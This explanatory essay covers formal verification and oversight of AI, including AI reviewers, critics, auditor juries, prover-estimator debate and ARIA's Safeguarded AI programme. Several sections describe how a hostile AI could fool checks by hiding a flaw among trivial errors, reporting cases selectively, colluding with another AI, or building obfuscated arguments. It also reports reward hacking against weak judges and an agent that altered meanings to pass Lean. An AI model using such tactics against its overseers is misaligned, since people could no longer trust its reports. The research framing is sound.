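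Deciding whether an action counts as harmful under Beckers and colleagues' definition can also take an impractical amount of computation when a model has many variables. They expect the relevant models to be small, but Richens and colleagues doubt this because even a simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes.

### What happens when a system optimises for a proxy

One way to avoid defining harm is to use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. A hospital might count unplanned readmissions, for example. But a proxy may stop being reliable once someone tries to optimise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A system that has to keep readmissions low could do so by treating patients well or by persuading sick people to stay at home.

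A rough calculation shows why a small flaw can matter. Suppose a million plans satisfy the proxy, and 100 of them are harmful. A system that picks one at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a harmful plan. But if it picks the plan that does best at its task, and the harmful plans do better because they skip precautions that take time or resources, it will pick one of the 100 even if it has no wish to do harm.

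Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when an agent translated textbook statements into Lean. The agent could keep revising a translation until Lean accepted it as well formed, which is a proxy for being correct. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed the comparison with the original. Some corrections had made the Lean code valid by changing its meaning.

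Dalrymple and colleagues reduce this pressure by requiring safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which removes the incentive to take the safety measure to extremes. If the rule is that a tank's level must stay at or below 9, for example, the system gains nothing by pushing it down to 2. But a system optimized for its main task still has an incentive to look for plans that satisfy the rule as written without reducing its performance on that task. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a system is good at planning.

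Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data fit several different accounts of what people want, even when the data is unlimited. The learned specification is also usually hard to read, so people can't audit it as they could a written rule. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should aim for, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer those approaches. It still weakens the standard reply to the circularity objection.

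### Narrow requirements

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state than "don't drive humanity extinct". They think it is "quite easy" to write a formal specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. It might require that a user's session open only if someone has just entered that user's current password. A security engineer can understand and test such a rule without a theory of harm, whether or not an AI wrote it.

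The rule covers only what it mentions, so an intruder with a stolen password satisfies it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves write that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code might have been valid throughout those years and still have given little protection against anyone who guessed the code.

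A similar example is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make any sequence on a list of pathogens. People can check the list against what biologists know. But the guarantee doesn't cover a new pathogen missing from the list, and a customer could order a listed sequence in pieces and join them unless the rule also covers fragments. Dalrymple and colleagues mention other narrow guarantees, such as that AI hardware works only in a certain place or for a limited time, or that people can switch it off remotely.

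Several such guarantees together can protect people better than any one of them. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The attack needs every stage to succeed, so a reliable safeguard at one stage is enough to stop it. But some of the safeguards they propose aren't narrow. The AI that designs molecules would have to prove that its designs are safe for humans, which brings back the problem of defining harm. Their larger aim of an AI that provably never lies and never invents bioweapons raises the same problem. Narrow requirements can close off known routes to disaster, including some very important ones, but they don't show that a powerful AI has no other route.

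### Over-cautious and system-level requirements

Another way to deal with disagreement is to forbid more than necessary. Suppose some people think a tank becomes dangerous when the level passes 10, while others put the limit at 8.5 because the pipes leak. If the specification keeps the level at or below 5, they don't have to settle the question. To approve the rule, they only have to agree that everything it allows is acceptable, which is easier to check than an exact boundary. An error that makes the rule too strict makes the system less useful but doesn't make it less safe.

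Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using more than one specification. If these define harm differently, a cautious system could be required to satisfy all of them. For example, a customer who leaves a 20% tip does not harm the waiter by either the American or the European default. But each extra definition rules out more actions, and if an AI supplies all the definitions, they may all leave out the same thing.

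Over-cautious rules work best when doing nothing is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI has no incentive to influence the outside world or find out about it. People might accept this for a system that only proves theorems, but it would defeat the purpose of one that runs a hospital. Doing nothing can also cause harm. On Beckers and colleagues' account, failing to water a neighbour's plants after promising to do so can count as a cause of the damage. A system that sends out ambulances can't avoid every disputed case by sending none. Over-cautious rules for such systems can cover some specific dangers, but rules that cover every possible harm may leave no permitted action.

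Another way to avoid definitions is to set requirements for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can formalise safety for a whole self-driving car even when they can't formalise correctness for the parts that recognise objects. For example, nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so it is very hard to specify when the car's camera software has recognised one correctly, but people can require that the car never hits one.

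This covers much of what people want from a car, because most of the harm they fear is physical and involves a collision. They still need a world model that includes pedestrians and a rule for situations in which every option ends in a crash, as in Bob's case. For a chatbot, the relevant system would include everyone who acts on its advice. A requirement for that system would have to state which of these people's later misfortunes count as harm, and which of those harms the chatbot caused.

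## Does the circularity return when AI helps with the checking?

A city wants an AI-written program to run the pumps and valves of its water network. A proof checker can confirm that the program is safe according to a mathematical model of the network. But an AI also wrote the model, which contains 5,000 assumptions about pipes, weather and customers. The city's engineers have time to investigate about 50 of these, so they ask a second AI to read all 5,000.

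The circularity objection was that people end up trusting the AI that wrote the evidence. If another AI reviews the evidence, they have to trust that AI too. Asking a third AI to check the reviewer leads to a regress, because the question of whether to trust the AI then arises about the third.

### One model and its reviewers

| What happens | What people can check themselves | What they have to take on trust |
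|---|---|---|
| An AI writes the control program and its safety proof | The proof, with a proof checker | Nothing about the AI |
| The same AI writes the 5,000 assumptions | About 50 of them | That the rest are true |
| A reviewing AI reads all 5,000 and reports 45 errors | The 45 reports | That the other 4,955 are true |
| Another AI rereads those 4,955 and reports 4 more errors | The 4 reports | That the other 4,951 are true |
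| One more AI confirms that the reviews were thorough | Nothing new | That the same 4,951 are true |

Unproved judgement enters when the AI writes the model, and no reviewer removes it. Reviewers only shorten the list.

That still helps a lot if the reviewers are merely fallible. Suppose 50 of the assumptions are false, and each reviewer finds 90% of the errors that remain. The first finds 45, and the next finds four or five of the last five. But a hostile reviewer can produce a very similar report by pointing out 45 real but harmless errors and leaving out the one about rain that will cause a flood. The engineers would correct the 45 and become more confident without good reason.

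The regress stops when people reach something they can check themselves, such as a proof, a measurement or a single counterexample. It also stops if they have another reason to trust a reviewer, for instance that it is too limited to be dangerous. Researchers use the term *bootstrapping* for starting with helpers people can trust and using them to build or check more capable ones.

A reviewer that never makes a false claim would help. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, call such a system *accurate*, even if it sometimes answers "don't know", and *trusted* if people assume it is accurate. They prove that for any accurate, trusted system, there is a program that people can easily show will always halt, although the system can never confirm this.

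The proof resembles Turing's argument about halting. If the reviewer is accurate, the program always halts, because it runs other programs only when the reviewer has confirmed that they halt. But the program is built so that, if the reviewer ever confirmed that it always halts, the program would have to return an output different from its own.

This limit does little harm, since a reviewer that sometimes answers "don't know" is still safe to use. It matters more that accuracy is a fact about the system, while trust is an assumption people may make on incomplete evidence. People can trust a hostile reviewer that has behaved well so far even though it isn't accurate, and adding another reviewer does not make that assumption true.

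### A prover that knows only mathematics

The prover that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which would know little about the outside world, may do nothing except add formal facts to a library. Its training method follows a 2020 paper by Christian Szegedy, one of their co-authors:

1. An AI system at level 3 of Anthropic's scale indexes the literature of mathematics and computer science, so that other models can look things up in it.
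2. Language models pick out definitions and statements from these texts and translate them into a formal language. They learn to do this from translations that people have verified, and by translating statements there and back and comparing the result with the original.
3. Another model, the prover, learns from existing formal proofs and then tries to prove the translated statements.
4. If the prover succeeds, and the formal statement helps to prove other statements as its informal original does, the translation counts as correct and the translating model learns from it.
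5. The prover learns from its own successful proofs, and the loop continues with two better models.

If the proof checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, even if the prover is hostile. The danger is a bug in the checker, of the kind that AI models helped find in Lean's kernel. A system trained on the whole computer science literature would be well prepared to look for one.

The translations are less secure, because this part of the loop works against a fallible translator but not a hostile one. In the earlier example from calculus, swapping "some" and "every" made a theorem trivially true. A prover would prove it at once, but it would be useless for proving anything else, so the fourth step would probably catch the error. But usefulness is only a rough test of whether a translation keeps the original meaning. A theorem with one extra condition may be just as useful in nearly every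 proof, and a hostile translator could choose a condition that matters only in the case it is targeting.

The prover's ignorance limits its potential to seek power but also makes it useless for reviewing the city's 5,000 assumptions. It can't learn from the mathematical literature which of the city's valves stick in cold weather, and an AI that knows such things can't be limited by the same ignorance.

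### Critics that find counterexamples

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to find cases in which two candidates give different answers. Suppose one candidate rule for the water network is that no district may go without water for more than an hour, and another is that no household may. A critic might describe a burst pipe that cuts off a single street for a day while the rest of the district has water, which the first rule allows and the second forbids. People can confirm that by applying both rules to the case, whatever the critic's motives, just as they can confirm that an input breaks a program by running it.

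The witness proves that the rules differ, but people still have to decide which one they want. A hostile critic can influence that decision by choosing which cases to report. If it reports a hundred true cases in which the stricter rule is a nuisance and none in which that rule saves lives, people may choose the worse rule. It can also hide one important objection among thousands of trivial ones.

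If the critic reports nothing, people have nothing to check. How much its silence should reassure them depends on how likely it is to be honest. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the city's model contains a serious flaw, and an honest critic would find it 90% of the time. If the critic is certainly honest and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9%. If there is a 20% chance that the critic is hostile and would hide any flaw, it falls only to about 22%. With a critic that is certainly hostile, it stays at 50%. (These figures assume that the critic's hostility has nothing to do with whether there is a flaw. If the same AI wrote the model, the two probably go together, and silence is worth even less.)

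People could plant errors to see how many the critic catches. This measures carelessness well, but a hostile critic that can tell planted errors from real ones will report the planted ones and hide the rest.

### Auditors built separately

Using several auditors seems a natural remedy, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention using several different AI models to detect malicious inputs. As with proof checkers, this helps most if the auditors fail independently.

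It is hard to find AI checkers whose mistakes are independent. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. In principle one could choose judges whose mistakes differ, but that requires knowing in advance which cases each will get wrong. Letting the models debate made the results worse, and no debating group did better than its strongest member alone.

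The jury scores can't establish why models make the same mistakes, but a likely reason is that developers train them on overlapping collections of public text. If a widely copied handbook gives the wrong failure rate for a type of pump, AI auditors from three companies may all accept that figure. Using auditors from different companies gives some protection against one company's errors, but not against errors in their shared training data.

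When some auditors may be hostile, the engineers do better to investigate every flaw that any auditor reports than to let the auditors vote, because two hostile auditors can outvote an honest one. One honest, competent auditor is then enough, since people can check its finding whatever the others claim. If each of three auditors has a 20% chance of being hostile, independently of the others, the chance that all three are hostile is only 0.8% (0.2³). If they are copies of one system, that chance may be close to 20%. The Hugging Face breach showed that many agents running on one model can join in the same unwanted behaviour.

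### Debate between two AIs

In debate, one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who wins. Developers train both AIs on the results, so the critic earns reward by exposing the other's mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large software change. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The two AIs narrow their disagreement to which version of a software library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

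A dishonest debater can exploit this procedure by making an argument whose flaw its opponent can't locate. Suppose the debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Its opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so one of these claims must be false. But finding out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

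Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this problem by changing the critic's task. A *prover* answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. An *estimator* assigns a probability to each subclaim, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, states whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a person judges what remains. If the prover is right about the direction of an error, it gains in proportion to the error's size, and the estimator loses the same amount.

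Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover therefore earns very little from a flaw it can't locate.

### What the debate theorem assumes

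The main guarantee is that the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5*ε* at any equilibrium. Here, an equilibrium means that the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator responds, and neither can do noticeably better. The guarantee requires the prover to have an argument in which it can answer every subclaim correctly. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a chance *δ* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρδ* of being wrong. Each condition may fail for at most a fraction *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument.

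In one example from the paper, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. For this claim *ρ* is 4. With three levels and *ε* = 0.01, the theorem then guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions, but only if each condition holds for all except about 4 in 100,000 questions. With ten levels, each condition must hold for all except about 1 in 400 million.

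Safety arguments tend to be less stable than arguments that rest on a majority of studies, because they often need every assumption to be true. If a conclusion needs ten subclaims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the risks can add up to 10%, so *ρ* is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise less work than checking the full argument only when *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims. Redundancy would help, as in a network where any two of five safety valves are enough.

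Of the four replies, debate has the strongest theoretical answer to a hostile author. For every dishonest strategy of the prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each claim has few subclaims. It doesn't have to be honest by nature, because the rules reward it for good estimates. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) builds on the same idea and requires both debaters to be honest when each plays its best strategy.

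The guarantee doesn't cover two hostile AIs that cooperate. The estimator could accept a false subclaim and give up some reward to help the prover. Training should discourage this, but only if the AIs end up pursuing the reward. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it could still hold if an AI answered 95% of them correctly and lied about the city's water network.

The theorem also treats human judgement as the truth about the smallest claims. This is reasonable for a claim about the version of a software library. But if the last claim is that no storm will ever add more than 20 units of water to a reservoir, the debate ends with people judging something they may not know.

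An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, a result about how to check AI. The error came from the definition of stability. The first readers missed it, and three of the co-authors later found and corrected it.

### Experiments with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

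In early trials, the critic learned to win by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, though they admit this can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point. They think training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

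They also prompted the model to act in a misaligned way in one version of the experiment. Training still raised its accuracy, and debate did better than the setup without a critic. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a hostile helper. But a model that starts out following a bad instruction is easier to correct than one that protects an aim of its own and knows when developers are training it. Both debaters were also the same model with different prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about collusion.

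The judge could in principle work out the answer to a mathematics problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that many other experiments gave debaters a text that the judge could not see. In those experiments, debate could help by revealing evidence from the text, which is similar to what a critic does when it presents a counterexample.

Results with human judges are more encouraging than those with weaker AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. People did no better than before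 when a single AI argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

This experiment matches the case of one honest and one dishonest AI quite well, since one debater always defended a falsehood. The honest side had an advantage, but more than four in ten people still chose the wrong answer after the debate, which is far too many for a safety guarantee. A weighted vote among several people did better, with 65.3% accuracy. No panel of AI judges, of any size, was significantly more accurate after debate. On panels of similar judges, a lone judge who was right gave way more often than a lone judge who was wrong. On diverse panels, the pattern was reversed.

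Kenton and colleagues expect that developers may use each generation of AI to judge the next. The judge would then be one more AI reviewer in the regress, and experiments so far give little reason to think it could withstand a determined opponent.

### How Safeguarded AI divides the work

Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), assigns most of the searching and writing to AI and the final audit to people. In the programme's current thesis, from May 2026, ARIA describes fleets of AI agents that produce programs, models and proofs. A small checker accepts or rejects each proof. People concentrate on the specifications and the assumptions around them, because most of the remaining trust lies there.

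The agents may also produce other certificates that are hard to find and easy to check. One type is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that never increases as a system runs and so keeps the system within limits. Energy does this for a weight on a spring. For complicated systems, ARIA wants to train neural networks to serve as these certificates. A sound check would reject a bad certificate even if a hostile agent proposed it.

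ARIA is funding tools that help people audit the rest by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools would point people to the parts of a project that most need attention. The counterexamples are safe because people can check each one. Directing attention is riskier because a hostile AI can steer people away from the one false line in a long model.

Besides turning towards cybersecurity, the programme has dropped its own work on fine-tuning AI models and moved the £18 million set aside for that work to mathematical tools. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it did so because many of the necessary AI capabilities would probably soon exist anyway. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some teams are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects,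 with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call for proposals opened in September 2026. According to the call notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a central team will attack each verified system to test it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA lists the reliability of its AI agents among its open questions. It assumes that these agents can contribute a great deal without people having to trust them blindly, but concedes that how much they can contribute "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". An unreliable agent mostly wastes time if its job is to search for proofs, but it can invalidate the guarantee if it decides which assumptions people look at.
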